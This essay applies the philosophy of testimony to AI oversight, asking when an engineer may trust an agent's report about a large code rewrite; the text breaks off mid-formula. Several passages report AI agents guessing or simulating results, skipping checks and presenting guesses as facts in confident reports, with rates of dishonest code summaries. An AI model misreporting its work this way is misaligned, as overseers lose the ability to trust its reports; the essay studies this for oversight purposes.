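# When overseers should trust AI testimony based on the plausibility of its content

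## What is an overseer doing when it judges an AI's claim by its plausibility?

People give more and more work to AI systems and then read a report of how it went. The overseer is the person or team who has to accept, check or reject that report. Often the overseer cannot verify it, because there is too much work to go through or because the work takes skills the overseer lacks. The overseer then judges whether the report sounds right, which is easier. Philosophers study such judgments under the heading of testimony, meaning a statement that a speaker offers as true and that a hearer may believe because the speaker said it. They disagree about whether AI output qualifies, though *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that people already treat AI systems' factual claims as testimony.

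Suppose a company has a program that takes customers' payments. The company asks an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks on its own using software tools, to rewrite the program in a newer programming language. Days later, the agent reports that the rewrite is finished and the program behaves as it did before. The overseer is an engineer who knows the old program well but cannot read all the new code.

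The engineer can find that report plausible for its content or for its style. Plausibility of content is how likely a claim is given what the overseer already believes, whoever makes it. If the engineer thinks that large rewrites nearly always change something, then the claim that nothing changed starts out unlikely, and it would be just as unlikely coming from a human contractor. Plausibility of style is how much a statement sounds like the work of someone who knows the subject. A report that names the right modules and mentions the rounding of fractional cents sounds knowledgeable, and it would sound just as knowledgeable if the new program were getting the amounts wrong.

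The example resembles a real case. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript, and in May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 translate it from the language Zig to Rust. (Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.) *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner 2026) reports that the original had 535,496 lines, and that the translation took 11 days and added just over a million. No human reviewer reads that many lines before approving a change.

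### Five ways to assess a claim

The philosopher P.D. Magnus has listed the methods people use when they meet a claim online and have to decide whether to believe it. Magnus (2009), in *On Trusting Wikipedia*, gave five:

- Authority: believe the claim because it comes from an established, trustworthy source.
- Plausibility of style: give the claim more credit if its author writes like someone who knows the field.
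- Plausibility of content: ask whether the claim itself is credible, given what one already knows.
- Calibration: test the source on matters one knows about, and extend the trust to the rest.
- Sampling: compare several sources and believe what they agree on.

In *On trusting chatbots* (2025), Magnus applied the same list to systems like ChatGPT and concluded that they undermine every item on it to some degree. Magnus argues that calibration suffers because a chatbot's accuracy on one topic is little guide to its accuracy on another, and that sampling suffers because asking several chatbots is hardly better than asking one.

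The case against relying on style is the easiest to accept. Among people, fluency in the language of a field tends to come with some knowledge of it, because people usually learn the two together. A language model learns to produce text that resembles what experts write, so its fluency is not much evidence of knowledge. Readers still respond to style. *Lighthouse* (2026) points to earlier work in which citations raised users' trust in a chatbot even when the citations were random, and *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators accepted a chatbot's content less critically when its wording was more convincing. An overseer who asks whether a claim sounds right is therefore judging style as well as content, and a well-written report can make its claim seem likelier than the engineer's own knowledge would warrant.

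### Rejecting what sounds absurd, accepting what sounds right

Plausibility of content has a negative use and a positive one. In the negative use, the hearer rejects a claim because it is too wild. Magnus (2009) gives the example of a website reporting that a conspiracy of Idaho potato farmers arranged Princess Diana's death. A reader should not believe this even if the site is otherwise trustworthy. Similarly, if the agent reported that the new payment program charges customers before they have placed an order, the engineer would know without opening the code that something was wrong with the program or the report.

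In the positive use, the hearer accepts a claim because it sounds right. The engineer believes "Behavior unchanged" because a competent rewrite should leave behavior unchanged and because the engineer has heard the same claim from competent people before.

Magnus (2009) allowed implausibility to count against a claim, but not plausibility to count in its favor. Anyone with some imagination can make up a credible explanation for any event, so "the plausibility of a claim provides no positive reason to believe it." A small calculation supports this. Suppose a hearer's intuition is good enough to accept every true claim and reject 95% of false ones. If 900 of 1,000 claims are false, the hearer will accept all 100 true claims and 45 false ones, so nearly one in three of the accepted claims will be false. If only 500 are false, that share drops to about one in twenty. How strongly a claim's sounding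 right supports it therefore depends on what proportion of the claims being judged are false, which the hearer usually doesn't know.

Taken literally, "no positive reason" is too strong, because in the calculation passing the test raises a claim's chance of being true from 10% to 69%. The argument does establish a narrower point, that passing the test adds next to nothing when the claims have already been through a similar one. Wikipedia's editors have deleted most of what sounds wrong, so nearly everything left on the page would pass the reader's test too. The engineer is in a similar position if the agent has already thrown out every version of the code that failed in some obvious way.

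By 2025, Magnus's position had changed. Sounding plausible is still not enough, especially if the speaker is offering a guess, but Magnus now holds that a sincere assertion of a plausible claim might be reason enough to believe it, above all when the stakes are low. (The 2009 paper had made a partial exception for trivia.) Magnus does not mention the change in the newer paper. The two positions are probably best reconciled by treating the sincere assertion as the main reason for belief. A colleague who tells the engineer flatly that nothing has changed is asserting something they think they know. Otherwise, they would have said "it should be fine" or "I haven't tested refunds." The claim's plausibility then only needs to rule out a gross mistake.

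This is also why Magnus rejects the positive use of plausibility for chatbots and keeps only the negative use. On his view, a chatbot doesn't distinguish between conjecture and assertion. The confidence or doubt it expresses is a setting that varies independently of the claim, so any of its plausible answers could be an unlabeled guess.

### Do chatbots model only discourse?

That conclusion rests on the premise that all a chatbot has is "a model of discourse." Magnus argues that it has learned which words follow which and has no separate grasp of the things the words are about. His examples date from 2023. Asked about the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis," ChatGPT replied that it was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, an error that is obvious from the name itself. Magnus notes that exchanges about this thesis with ChatGPT 3.5 went badly throughout that year. In another case,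 a judge fined two lawyers for citing court opinions that did not exist. ChatGPT had assured one of them that it had found the cases in legal databases, which it could not consult.

Old examples don't refute the argument by themselves, because the premise is about a whole kind of system. Magnus also anticipated the obvious counterexample, Othello-GPT. Researchers trained this small language model only on transcripts of the board game Othello, and it turned out to hold an internal record of the board. Magnus replies that a chatbot trains on all sorts of text, so any such record inside it would be a "virtual model inside its model of all of discourse."

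Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, assemble evidence that makes this reply hard to defend. When researchers flipped a disc in Othello-GPT's internal record of the board, the model produced moves that were legal on the altered board and illegal on the real one, so the record was driving the output. Such structures also appear in general chatbots. Claude 3 Sonnet had an internal feature that became active for the Golden Gate Bridge across languages and in images, and when researchers turned the feature up to ten times its usual maximum, the chatbot described itself as the bridge. *From Tokens to States* (2026) adds the example of Meta's Llama-2, which encodes geographic locations and dates. Even if we call all of this "virtual", a virtual board that tracks the real one is enough for an overseer, who needs to know whether the system's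 reports vary with how things are.

What models achieved in 2026 also shows that the premise is false in its strong form. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a model that solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Formalizing a proof means writing it so that a computer can check every step, so text that merely resembles a proof fails. Bun's port passed an existing test suite with over a million individual checks.

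A weaker worry remains that a model's claim may come from a shortcut rather than from tracking the situation, and an overseer can't tell which from the text alone. Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its board in the last few moves of a game, perhaps because crude rules of thumb take less computation by then, and Beckmann and Queloz conclude that sophisticated and shallow mechanisms coexist in the same model. *From Word to World* (2025) found strong evidence that language models can predict how a text-based environment will change, but their robustness depended on how well the training data covered the situation. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) cites studies in which models failed at multi-step causal reasoning and at keeping track of a changing state, which is roughly what a payment program has to do.

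The last claim, that chatbots cannot mark a guess as a guess, is false. One piece of the Bun port set the size of a memory block to 64, and a comment, one line out of a million, labeled the number as a stand-in until a later phase of the work. The stand-in stayed in the code and cut the number of file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that real projects hit. Developers also train models to express uncertainty. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party guide to an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, the company's idea of honesty includes expressing suitable uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low.

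Models do not reliably say when they are guessing. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gave agents tasks they could not complete and found that they frequently guessed or simulated a result, then returned a confident answer with no warning. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), which summarizes Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, reports six recurring patterns of failure in 886 real sessions inside the company. The model sometimes skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. The rates can differ greatly between models. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's digest of the *System Card*, gives the share of dishonest code summaries as 4.6% for Fable 5 and 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6.

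Whether Magnus's "cannot" holds therefore depends on how often the payment agent flags its guesses. If it does so nearly every time, an unhedged "behavior unchanged" is informative, and the engineer can treat the claim's plausibility as a reason to believe it, much as with a colleague's claim. If it rarely does, Magnus is right in practice. The engineer cannot tell from the report which is the case, since an honest report and a bluff may use the same words.

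### Believing, acting and checking

So far "accepting" a claim has covered three things, and the engineer can do one without the others. The engineer can believe, with more or less confidence, that the program's behavior is unchanged. They can act on the claim by switching customers over to the new program. Or they can check it, for instance by running last month's payments through both versions and comparing the results, which doesn't require an opinion on whether the claim is true.

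Once all the tests passed on every platform, Sumner merged the port into the project's main code, which committed the team to it. But Sumner was, in the post's words, "not yet confident enough to release it" to users, who download Bun over 22 million times a month. The same level of confidence was enough for merging but not for release. The team kept checking the port, completing 11 rounds of security review and setting up automated testing that has run Bun's parsers 100 billion times on generated input and led to around 15 proposed fixes.

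The distinction also applies to Magnus's remark about low stakes. If the payment program handled only an office coffee fund, the claim "behavior unchanged" would be no more likely to be true, but a mistake would cost less, so the engineer could reasonably act on the claim with less confidence. Some of what the 2025 paper presents as reasons to believe a claim is probably better read as reasons it is acceptable to act on the claim.

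Most overseers will also use plausibility to decide what to check, looking first at whatever in a report seems odd. This is sensible when time is limited, but it makes them less likely to check claims that are wrong but plausible.

In those errors, the overseer accepts a plausible falsehood, which is one of the two ways the method fails. Bun's port passed every test but still introduced 19 known regressions (things that had worked before and now did not), all of which the team has fixed. Most came from code that reads the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the original called a function inside an "assert" statement, a built-in sanity check that Zig runs in every version of the program. The Rust counterpart looks almost identical, but the compiler removes it, including the function call, from the version that ships to users. The developers' own test builds still worked.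 If the lost call had been the one that records a refund, an engineer comparing the two payment programs line by line could easily have approved the new code.

The other mistake is to reject a true claim because it seems implausible. Sumner did not expect the port to work at first, and estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do it by hand. An overseer who judged by ordinary rewrites would have had good reason to dismiss a report that one person and a set of AI agents had done it in 11 days. Magnus noticed a similar problem on Wikipedia, where editors may delete true statements because they seem counterintuitive. Wrongly rejecting a claim is also harder to discover than wrongly accepting one. If the engineer wrongly accepts the rewrite, a customer's payment will probably go astray and somebody will complain, but if the engineer wrongly rejects it,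 the company keeps its old program and most likely never finds out that the new one worked.

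## What entitles a hearer to believe what it is told, and does AI output count?

To learn anything from the payment agent's report, the engineer has to get from "the agent wrote that behavior is unchanged" to "behavior is unchanged." Philosophers have long argued about what makes that step legitimate, mostly with human speakers in mind. They disagree mainly about whether a hearer needs a reason to trust the speaker before believing, or may believe until a reason for doubt turns up. Content plays some role in every account, though usually a smaller one than overseers give it.

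### Reasons to trust the speaker

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists hold that a hearer may believe a speaker only with positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and those reasons cannot themselves rest on more testimony. The hearer must also have no standing defeater, which is information indicating that the claim is false or unlikely to be true. The view is called reductionism because it reduces trust in testimony to perception, memory and inference. It goes back at least to David Hume, and its main purpose is to rule out gullibility. Without the need for positive reasons, a reader could justifiably believe a random blogger just because they had no reason not to.

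Global reductionists look for reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable. But to check that Alice usually tells the truth, a hearer may need Bill's word, and then Carly's word about Bill. Nobody has time to personally confirm more than a small fraction of what they have heard about history or medicine. Testimony is also too varied for a single rate of reliability to be useful, since people report their taste in music much more accurately than they report on politics. This last problem is the worst for overseers. An engineer who knew that 95% of AI systems' statements were true would still not know how often "behavior unchanged" is true after a rewrite of this size.

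Local reductionists ask only for reasons to trust this speaker, about this matter, on this occasion. *Against Gullibility* (Elizabeth Fricker, 1994) is the classic defense of this view. To a first approximation, Fricker counts a speaker as trustworthy about a claim if the claim would be true were the speaker to assert it. The reason this holds must be something about the speaker, such as their knowledge or character. Otherwise, a hearer who already knows that a shop is open could count anyone who says so as trustworthy about it, while learning nothing from them. Fricker therefore separates the hearer's prior evidence for the claim from the evidence that the speaker's assertion adds, given what the hearer knows about the speaker.

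The plausibility of a claim is a reason to believe it that the hearer had before being told. If the engineer believes the agent because competent rewrites don't change behavior, that reason was available before the report arrived. What the report adds depends on the agent, especially on whether it would have written the same sentence if refunds had stopped working. Independent grounds are reasons to trust a claim other than how likely it seemed to the overseer. On Fricker's account, a hearer who has none cannot gain knowledge from being told.

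The content of a claim matters when the claim is strange. If a reliable friend claims to have seen flying saucers, then on Fricker's account the hearer looks for an explanation. The friend may have gone crazy, be joking, have fallen for an elaborate trick, or have really seen them. Whether to believe the friend depends on which explanation is best.

Fricker's view demands less of hearers than it seems to. A hearer needn't investigate everyone who tells them the time, but must monitor the speaker throughout so that they would notice any signs of untrustworthiness. While monitoring, the hearer may presume that the speaker is sincere, and competent on everyday matters such as their own name, workplace or breakfast, though not on subjects that people often get wrong. Fricker bases these presumptions on the contingent facts that nearly everyone who seems sincere is sincere, and that nearly everyone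 is right about what they had for breakfast. The presumptions would lapse in a community where those facts did not hold, so they may not extend to AI.

Critics think even local reductionism is too demanding. Three-year-olds learn from their parents without evidence that parents are reliable. A traveler who asks a stranger the way to the hotel seems entitled to believe the answer while knowing almost nothing about the stranger. Some local reductionists reply that the traveler still knows a fair amount about such situations. These cases may well defeat local reductionism as a theory of all testimony, but they don't excuse the engineer from seeking evidence that the agent is reliable, because the engineer is an adult with access to the agent's logs.

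### Belief as the default

Non-reductionists take the child and the traveler as typical. They hold that a hearer has a presumptive right to believe what people say until a defeater turns up. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) summarizes the main arguments. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid held that God had given people a disposition to speak the truth and a matching disposition to believe what they hear. Modern defenders such as C.A.J. Coady argue instead that words could hardly have acquired stable, shared meanings unless most statements made with them were true. Tyler Burge argues that language preserves content between people as memory preserves it within one person, so a hearer may accept whatever is intelligible and presented as true "unless there are stronger reasons not to do so."

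For a non-reductionist, then, implausible content works as a defeater. An absurd claim cancels the hearer's permission to believe, while a plausible one leaves it unchanged, which is close to Magnus's negative use of plausibility. How much this protects hearers depends on what they can notice. The function call that disappeared from Bun's shipped version looked fine in both languages, so a reviewer reading that code would have had no defeater and would have been permitted to believe something false.

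The best-known counterexample to default trust in testimony is Jennifer Lackey's. You see some aliens drop a notebook, written in what appears to be English, which reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. You have no reason either to doubt or to believe the report, and believing it seems irrational. An overseer knows far more about a language model than anyone knows about those aliens. But if the problem with the notebook is that familiar facts about human speakers may not hold for its writers, then anyone who wants to extend default trust to AI has to explain why AI output doesn't have the same problem.

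Some non-reductionists also require the hearer to watch for defeaters, which brings them close to Fricker. The remaining dispute is whether the absence of warning signs is enough by itself, or whether the hearer also needs grounds to think that speakers of this kind are usually right.

### Does the speaker have to believe it?

Many philosophers on both sides have assumed that a speaker can pass on knowledge only if the speaker has it. Lackey disagrees, using the case of Stella, a creationist teacher. Stella does not believe that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, but she has read the textbooks and teaches it anyway, and her pupils seem to learn it from her. Lackey concludes that the speaker's statements must be reliable, but the speaker doesn't have to believe them. On her view, the hearer also needs some positive reasons, but only enough that relying on the speaker isn't irrational.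 Plausible content might give the hearer some of those reasons, but it can't make the statement reliable.

Of the main views, this one accommodates AI most easily, because an overseer could apply it without deciding whether the agent believes anything. Stella's lesson is reliable because she follows a good textbook, and if the agent copies the number of passed tests from a log into its report, that number is reliable in roughly the same way. But if the agent then writes that refunds behave as before, and it never ran a refund, the accurate number doesn't make that claim any more reliable.

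Richard Moran and other defenders of the assurance view think that focusing on reliability misses what is special about telling. Someone who tells a friend that the ice cream shop is open invites the friend to take their word for it. This guarantee is at least part of the friend's reason to believe, and on the assurance view it is not evidence. An assurance has to be given deliberately, unlike a fingerprint, which is evidence even if nobody meant to leave it. Content matters least on this account, because the hearer relies mainly on the speaker's vouching for the claim.

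Lackey objects with the case of Evelyn, who eavesdrops on the remark and knows everything the friend knows about the speaker. Nobody has assured Evelyn of anything, yet her belief seems as well justified as the friend's. Overseers are often in Evelyn's position, because they read messages that one agent wrote to another. If Lackey is right, they lose nothing by not being the one addressed, and I think the part of a guarantee that is useful to overseers survives the objection anyway.

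A speaker who has to answer for false claims has a reason to be careful. This is ordinary evidence that the speaker is reliable, and Evelyn can use it too.

### What hearers check in practice

Sperber and colleagues focus more on what hearers actually do than on what they are entitled to do. They argue that people have mental mechanisms for "epistemic vigilance" against being misinformed. They compare this to walking through a crowd. People trust strangers not to bump into them, but that trust depends on paying some attention to where everyone is going.

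Some of this vigilance concerns the source. A good informant has to be competent and also benevolent, meaning willing to share what they know, and both can change with the topic and the occasion. Joan may be a good source of information about Japanese prints, except when she is trying to sell one. The rest concerns content. To understand a sentence, a hearer calls up related beliefs and notices any conflict with them. Suppose you think Gil is a doctor and Lucy tells you he is 22. You have to doubt either what Lucy said or your belief that Gil is a doctor. This check takes little extra effort because it uses only the few beliefs that understanding the sentence brought to mind, but for the same reason it misses conflicts with other beliefs. An engineer who isn't thinking about refunds while reading the report won't notice that it conflicts with something they know about refunds.

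Some experiments suggest that people believe first and check later. Daniel Gilbert's team showed participants statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star," each followed by a signal that it was true or false. As the team predicted, people distracted during the signal remembered false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues object that it didn't matter to the participants if a Monishna was not a star. When another team used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father," the automatic acceptance disappeared. This fits the idea that checking takes effort and that people make the effort when a mistake would have consequences.

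However, hearers who check for lies often fail to detect them. Michaelian (2013), in *The Evolution of Testimony*, points out that people who try to tell lies from honest statements are right about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They look for the wrong signs. In a survey across 75 countries, 64% of people said that liars look away, but of 46 studies that tested this, five found that liars avert their gaze more, six found that truth-tellers do, and 35 found no relationship. Graham, in *Deception detection research*, likewise concludes that the research has refuted the folk theory that liars give themselves away. This is also awkward for Fricker, who expects hearers to notice signs of insincerity in a speaker's manner.

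Michaelian also finds little support in the experiments with children that Sperber and colleagues cite. Young children do trust a "kind" puppet over a "mean" one, but the experimenters had told them which was which. Michaelian thinks that testimony is reliable mainly because most people are usually honest, and that vigilance contributes only a little.

Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, replies that speakers' honesty is largely an effect of hearers' vigilance. His position is easier to reconcile with Michaelian's than the exchange suggests, because hearers can be bad at spotting a lie as it happens and still deter lying, provided that enough lies are discovered later and liars suffer consequences. Michaelian's figures are evidence that hearers are bad at spotting lies, but they have little bearing on whether hearers deter them.

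Losing manner as a guide to honesty hardly matters to an overseer, since a written report has no gaze or tone of voice. Content is a slightly better guide. Michaelian notes that lies tend to be shorter and less plausible than honest statements, though such cues are few and mostly weak. Deterrence is harder to apply to an AI. The payment agent has no career to protect once the task is over. A false report can harm the agent's developer, or count against similar behavior in later training, but only if somebody discovers that it was false.

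### Can an AI testify?

Most of these theories are about persons. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, identifies three assumptions that lead philosophers to deny that machines can testify. A testifier must intend to testify, must be open to assessment as a rational and responsible agent, and must be something a hearer can trust, as opposed to merely relying on it. Freiman agrees that AI systems fail on all three counts and proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony," with its own conditions:

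- The output states a proposition, or allows the hearer to infer one.
- An AI generated the output and an algorithm delivered it, with no other human directly involved.
- The hearer experiences it much as they would experience the same testimony from a person.

A defibrillator's recorded instruction does not count as AI testimony, and neither does a text message from one's brother that a phone reads aloud, because no AI composed the words. The payment agent's report clearly counts.

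The agent's output would still qualify if the agent had made everything up, because none of the conditions concerns reliability. Freiman's full definition of gaining knowledge this way adds only that the claim must be true, so, taken literally, a lucky guess by the agent would give the engineer knowledge. The condition about resembling a human speaker is also an odd one for an overseer to care about, since sounding human is a matter of style. The category may be useful for sorting kinds of output, but it doesn't help an overseer decide when to believe them.

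The objection that AI output is not testimony because AI systems lack intentions is weaker than it first looks. Freiman mentions Sylvia Plath's diaries, from which readers learn things that she may never have intended to tell them. Lackey's definition of testimony covers any communication that a hearer reasonably takes to convey the information, although Lackey elsewhere reserves testimony for persons. Fricker, in later work that Freiman discusses, calls automated railway announcements "fake testimony," but grants that a traveler who learns the voice is automated still has the same basis for believing the announcement.

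The lack of accountability is a more serious objection to treating AI output as testimony. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that asserting something is an action, that only a moral agent can take part in giving and assessing reasons, and that nobody can therefore hold a machine to account for the worth of its outputs. The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* argues, more practically, that people who publicly assert something should stake some of their reputation on it. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that language models cannot be cooperative speakers because people do not owe them the respect that such speakers are due. On this account, cooperative speakers respect their hearers by caring about getting things right for them, and hearers owe them respect in return.

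These arguments may show that an AI's output is not testimony in the full sense, but they don't show that it is inaccurate. A railway timetable can be accurate without owing anyone respect. Accountability gives a hearer some assurance that errors will have consequences for someone able to prevent them, and a company that is held liable for its agent's false reports can provide that assurance even if the agent itself cannot be blamed. Freiman likewise assigns responsibility to the people and institutions behind the system, but concedes that with "many hands" involved it is hard to say who is responsible. If the agent's developer disclaims all liability and the company that deployed it never checks its output, nobody able to prevent errors faces consequences for them.

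The replies published in 2026 take different positions. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, accepts AI testimony and regards Freiman's halfway category as unnecessary. Cummins (2026), in *Can Machines Testify?*, argues that the conditions restricting testimony to humans, or to living things, reflect intuitive bias rather than any structural requirement of testimony. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, would leave the concept of testimony unchanged and treat AI systems as if they were human testifiers, the way scientists use one system as a model to reason about another.

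Bell's proposal is the most useful of these to an overseer, because anyone using a model has to ask where it breaks down. The engineer can reason about the agent as if it were a contractor, but only when the two are alike in the respects that matter for the conclusion. Both can run tests and report the results. Only the contractor risks being sued for inventing them, so the engineer cannot apply to the agent any conclusion that depends on fear of a lawsuit. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) takes a similar approach. It borrows two requirements from the philosophy of testimony, competence and responsiveness to what the audience needs, and applies them to AI without attributing beliefs or intentions to it.

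### Does the default permission carry over?

If AI output can function as testimony, a non-reductionist might conclude that overseers may believe it by default. Whether that follows depends on why it is reasonable to believe people by default. Defenders of this default have appealed to the norms of a shared language, speakers' sincerity, and a design, by God or nature, that aims at truth.

The argument from shared language applies least well to AI. Human truthfulness helped to fix the meanings of the words language models use, but this implies little about how often the models' own statements are true. It implies little about any individual person either, since, as Fricker observes, one member of a community could lie constantly without the language breaking down. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a model trained on text inherits the products of testimonial practice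 without acquiring the standing of a testifier. That inheritance supports a claim only if people's corrections of one another about the subject have survived selection and training. The paper predicts that training will preserve the general features of a practice better than it preserves who said something, where it came from or what counts against it. If so, a model could be better at reproducing the form of a careful test report than at retaining the details that made such reports worth trusting.

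An AI system could still be subject to norms in a weaker sense if people found its false reports and the corrections changed what it reported later. To establish this, a developer would have to show that correcting false claims about one set of tasks makes the system more truthful about tasks it hasn't seen, including those where nobody is likely to check.

An AI could also be sincere in a thin sense, if what it reports matches what it internally represents. Evidence from Othello-GPT and larger related models suggests that they do have internal representations for reports to match. But a sentence that sounds sincere may not come from such a representation. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced language models' standard denials of consciousness through their training. The standard wording was almost absent from the huge body of text the models were trained on first, but frequent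 in the small set of example dialogues used later. Šekrst argues that two conditions, reference and causation, decide whether such self-reports are evidence: roughly, whether the words pick out the state they seem to describe, and whether that state helped to produce them.

The same test applies to "I checked the refunds." If the agent would have written this after any long coding task, because good reports in its training contained a similar sentence, then it is no evidence that the agent checked. Comparing such statements with the agent's logs would show whether they depend on what the agent did. The earlier experiments in which agents simulated results and reported them confidently are a reason not to assume that the statements do.

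Design for truth is the most promising of the three, since developers, unlike nature, can state their aims. If training rewarded a system for claims that matched checked outcomes, there is some reason to expect accuracy on claims of that kind, but if it rewarded answers that people liked, the system was designed for approval. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* reports Ruyant's (2026) view that chatbot outputs are props in a game of make-believe, where a sentence can be the right move in the game and false about the world. Ruyant limits this to systems that learn without direct input from the world. A coding agent that learned partly from whether its programs ran would be at least a partial exception, though a program that runs can still calculate refunds incorrectly. An overseer therefore needs evidence that the system has been accurate on the same sort of claim in cases where somebody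 has established the truth, because the developers' stated aim isn't enough.

An engineer who has looked at an agent's training and measured its accuracy no longer relies on a default entitlement to believe it. The engineer has positive reasons to trust it, which is what local reductionists require. A non-reductionist could object that the engineer didn't need to look, because if the agent is reliable and nothing counts against its claim that behavior is unchanged, the engineer may know the claim is true without being able to show it. That may be correct about knowledge, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide which of two agents to trust when only one is reliable and their reports read the same. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* draws on Edward Craig's account of the good informant for this point. A good informant must be competent and also have some detectable mark by which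 an inquirer can tell that they are.

Fricker's more limited default, which rests on facts about a population of speakers, does carry over. For AI, somebody has to establish those facts separately for each model and kind of claim, because rates of dishonest code summaries already differ widely between models from one company. Patterns of human reliability are a poor guide to them. People are nearly always right about what they have just done, so a hearer can presume competence there and be more careful about difficult subjects. Models now solve open problems in physics, yet several of their documented failures concern their own last few hours of work, such as whether they ran a check or guessed. An engineer who followed the human pattern would question the agent's grasp of currency rounding and believe that it had run the tests, when its claim about the tests could easily be the less reliable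 of the two.

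## How should the plausibility of a claim change trust in the claim and in its source?

If the engineer has a rough idea of how reliable the payment agent is, and the agent reports something the engineer thought unlikely, the engineer has to weigh the agent's reliability against the claim's improbability. The best-known rule for this comes from David Hume's essay "Of Miracles" (1748), which considers the extreme case of a witness who claims to have seen a dead man come back to life. Hume asks whether it would be a greater miracle for the event to have happened or for the witness to be lying or mistaken, and resolves to "always reject the greater miracle."

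### Miracles and lottery tickets

Hume's rule works well for a simple yes-or-no test. In *Weighing Up Hume's "Of Miracles"*, Millican (2024) imagines a genetic condition that affects one person in a million and a test that is right 99.9% of the time, whether or not the person has the condition. If a billion people took the test, 999 of the thousand with the condition would test positive, but so would 999,999 people without it. Only about one positive result in 1,002 would be correct. Most people would put the chance much higher because they ignore how rare the condition is. This mistake is now called the base rate fallacy, and Millican credits Hume with implicitly identifying it.

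Hume's rule works badly in other cases. Hume thought that an Indian prince who had never seen water freeze was right to disbelieve the first reports of ice, which suggests that nobody could learn of a surprising new phenomenon from someone else. Richard Price, who published Thomas Bayes's work on probability, objected in *Four Dissertations* using the example of a newspaper that is right two times in three. It prints nine unusual stories, such as a death by lightning or a birth of triplets. Each story is less likely than an error by the newspaper, so a follower of Hume would reject all nine, yet by assumption about six are true.

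Price's other example was a lottery. Any particular result is extremely improbable beforehand, but one ordinary report of it is enough to convince us. Millican puts numbers on this. A lottery has 1,000 tickets, and the clerk who takes down the winning number for the local newspaper gets it wrong 1% of the time. You hold ticket 718 and read that it has won. There are two ways this could have come about:

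- Ticket 718 won and the newspaper got it right. The chance of this is 0.1% × 99%, or 0.099%.
- Another ticket won (99.9%), the clerk made a mistake (1%), and out of 999 wrong numbers the mistake happened to be 718. The chance of this is about 0.001%.

A true report that you won is 99 times as likely as a false one, so you should be 99% confident that you have won. Under Hume's rule, you would compare the newspaper's 1% error rate with your 0.1% chance of winning and reject the report.

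Price concluded that "improbabilities as such do not lessen the capacity of testimony to report truth." He thought that if a witness with no motive to deceive is wrong one time in ten, anything the witness reports is 90% likely to be true. Earman, in *Hume's Abject Failure*, shows that this goes too far. If a ball is drawn from an urn holding one white ball and 999 black ones, and the witness mistakes the color one time in ten, a report of a white ball has a one in 112 chance of being true. Price made the same mistake in one of his own examples, where he claimed that a report of a black ball drawn from a heap of 99 white balls and one black one would be 90% likely to be true. If the witness is equally likely to misjudge either color, the correct figure is one in 12.

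The lottery and urn cases differ in how likely a mistaken witness is to make this particular report, even though the witness is equally reliable in both and the reported event can be equally improbable. A mistaken lottery witness could name any of 999 wrong numbers and will rarely name yours, while a witness who misjudges a black ball can only call it white. Earman also discusses a case from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace in which the lottery witness has an interest in number 79, perhaps because of a side bet. If every false report named 79, then in a lottery of 1,000 tickets the chance that a report of 79 was true would drop from 90% to one in 112, the same as in the urn case.

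Millican therefore revises Hume's maxim. Testimony can make an improbable event more likely than not only if a false report of that event would be even less probable than the event. To apply this, an overseer needs to know more than the source's overall error rate. Millican describes a prize draw with four possible outcomes, each 100 times rarer than the one before. A newspaper reports 97% of the results correctly, and its errors are spread evenly over the other outcomes. It is right 99.99% of the time when it reports the most common outcome, 49% of the time when it reports the second, and less than 1% of the time when it reports the third. Similarly, an AI agent that is right in 97% of its reports could be wrong nearly every time it reports something rare.

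"Behavior unchanged" is much more like the white ball than the lottery number. An agent that hasn't checked the program has few other things to say about it, so a large share of its false reports will be this sentence. Suppose the agent instead reports that refunds on split payments now come out one cent short. A careless agent could have made up thousands of other faults, so it was unlikely to make up this one. The engineer may have thought this fault very unlikely, but should take the report more seriously than that initial estimate suggests.

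### Updating belief and trust together

So far we have assumed that the hearer knows how reliable the witness is. An overseer usually doesn't know this, but can learn about a source from what it says. If a stranger tells you that the Earth is flat, you will probably trust the stranger less. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares several models that philosophers have proposed for this kind of inference. Bovens and Hartmann's model, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, is simple enough to work through by hand, though it is about scientific instruments rather than people.

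The model needs three numbers:

- h is the prior, the probability the overseer gives the claim before hearing it.
- r is the overseer's initial trust, the probability that the source is reliable.
- a is the chance that an unreliable source would make this claim anyway.

A reliable source makes the claim if and only if it is true. An unreliable source makes the claim with probability a, whether or not it is true. The model also assumes that the source's reliability is independent of the claim's truth.

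The overseer can then hear the claim in two ways. Either the source is reliable and the claim is true, which has probability rh, or the source is unreliable and makes the claim anyway, which has probability (1 − r)a. Trust after hearing the claim is the first probability as a share of the total:

trust = rh / [rh + (1 − r)a]

The claim is always true if it came from a reliable source, and true with probability h if it came from an unreliable one, so

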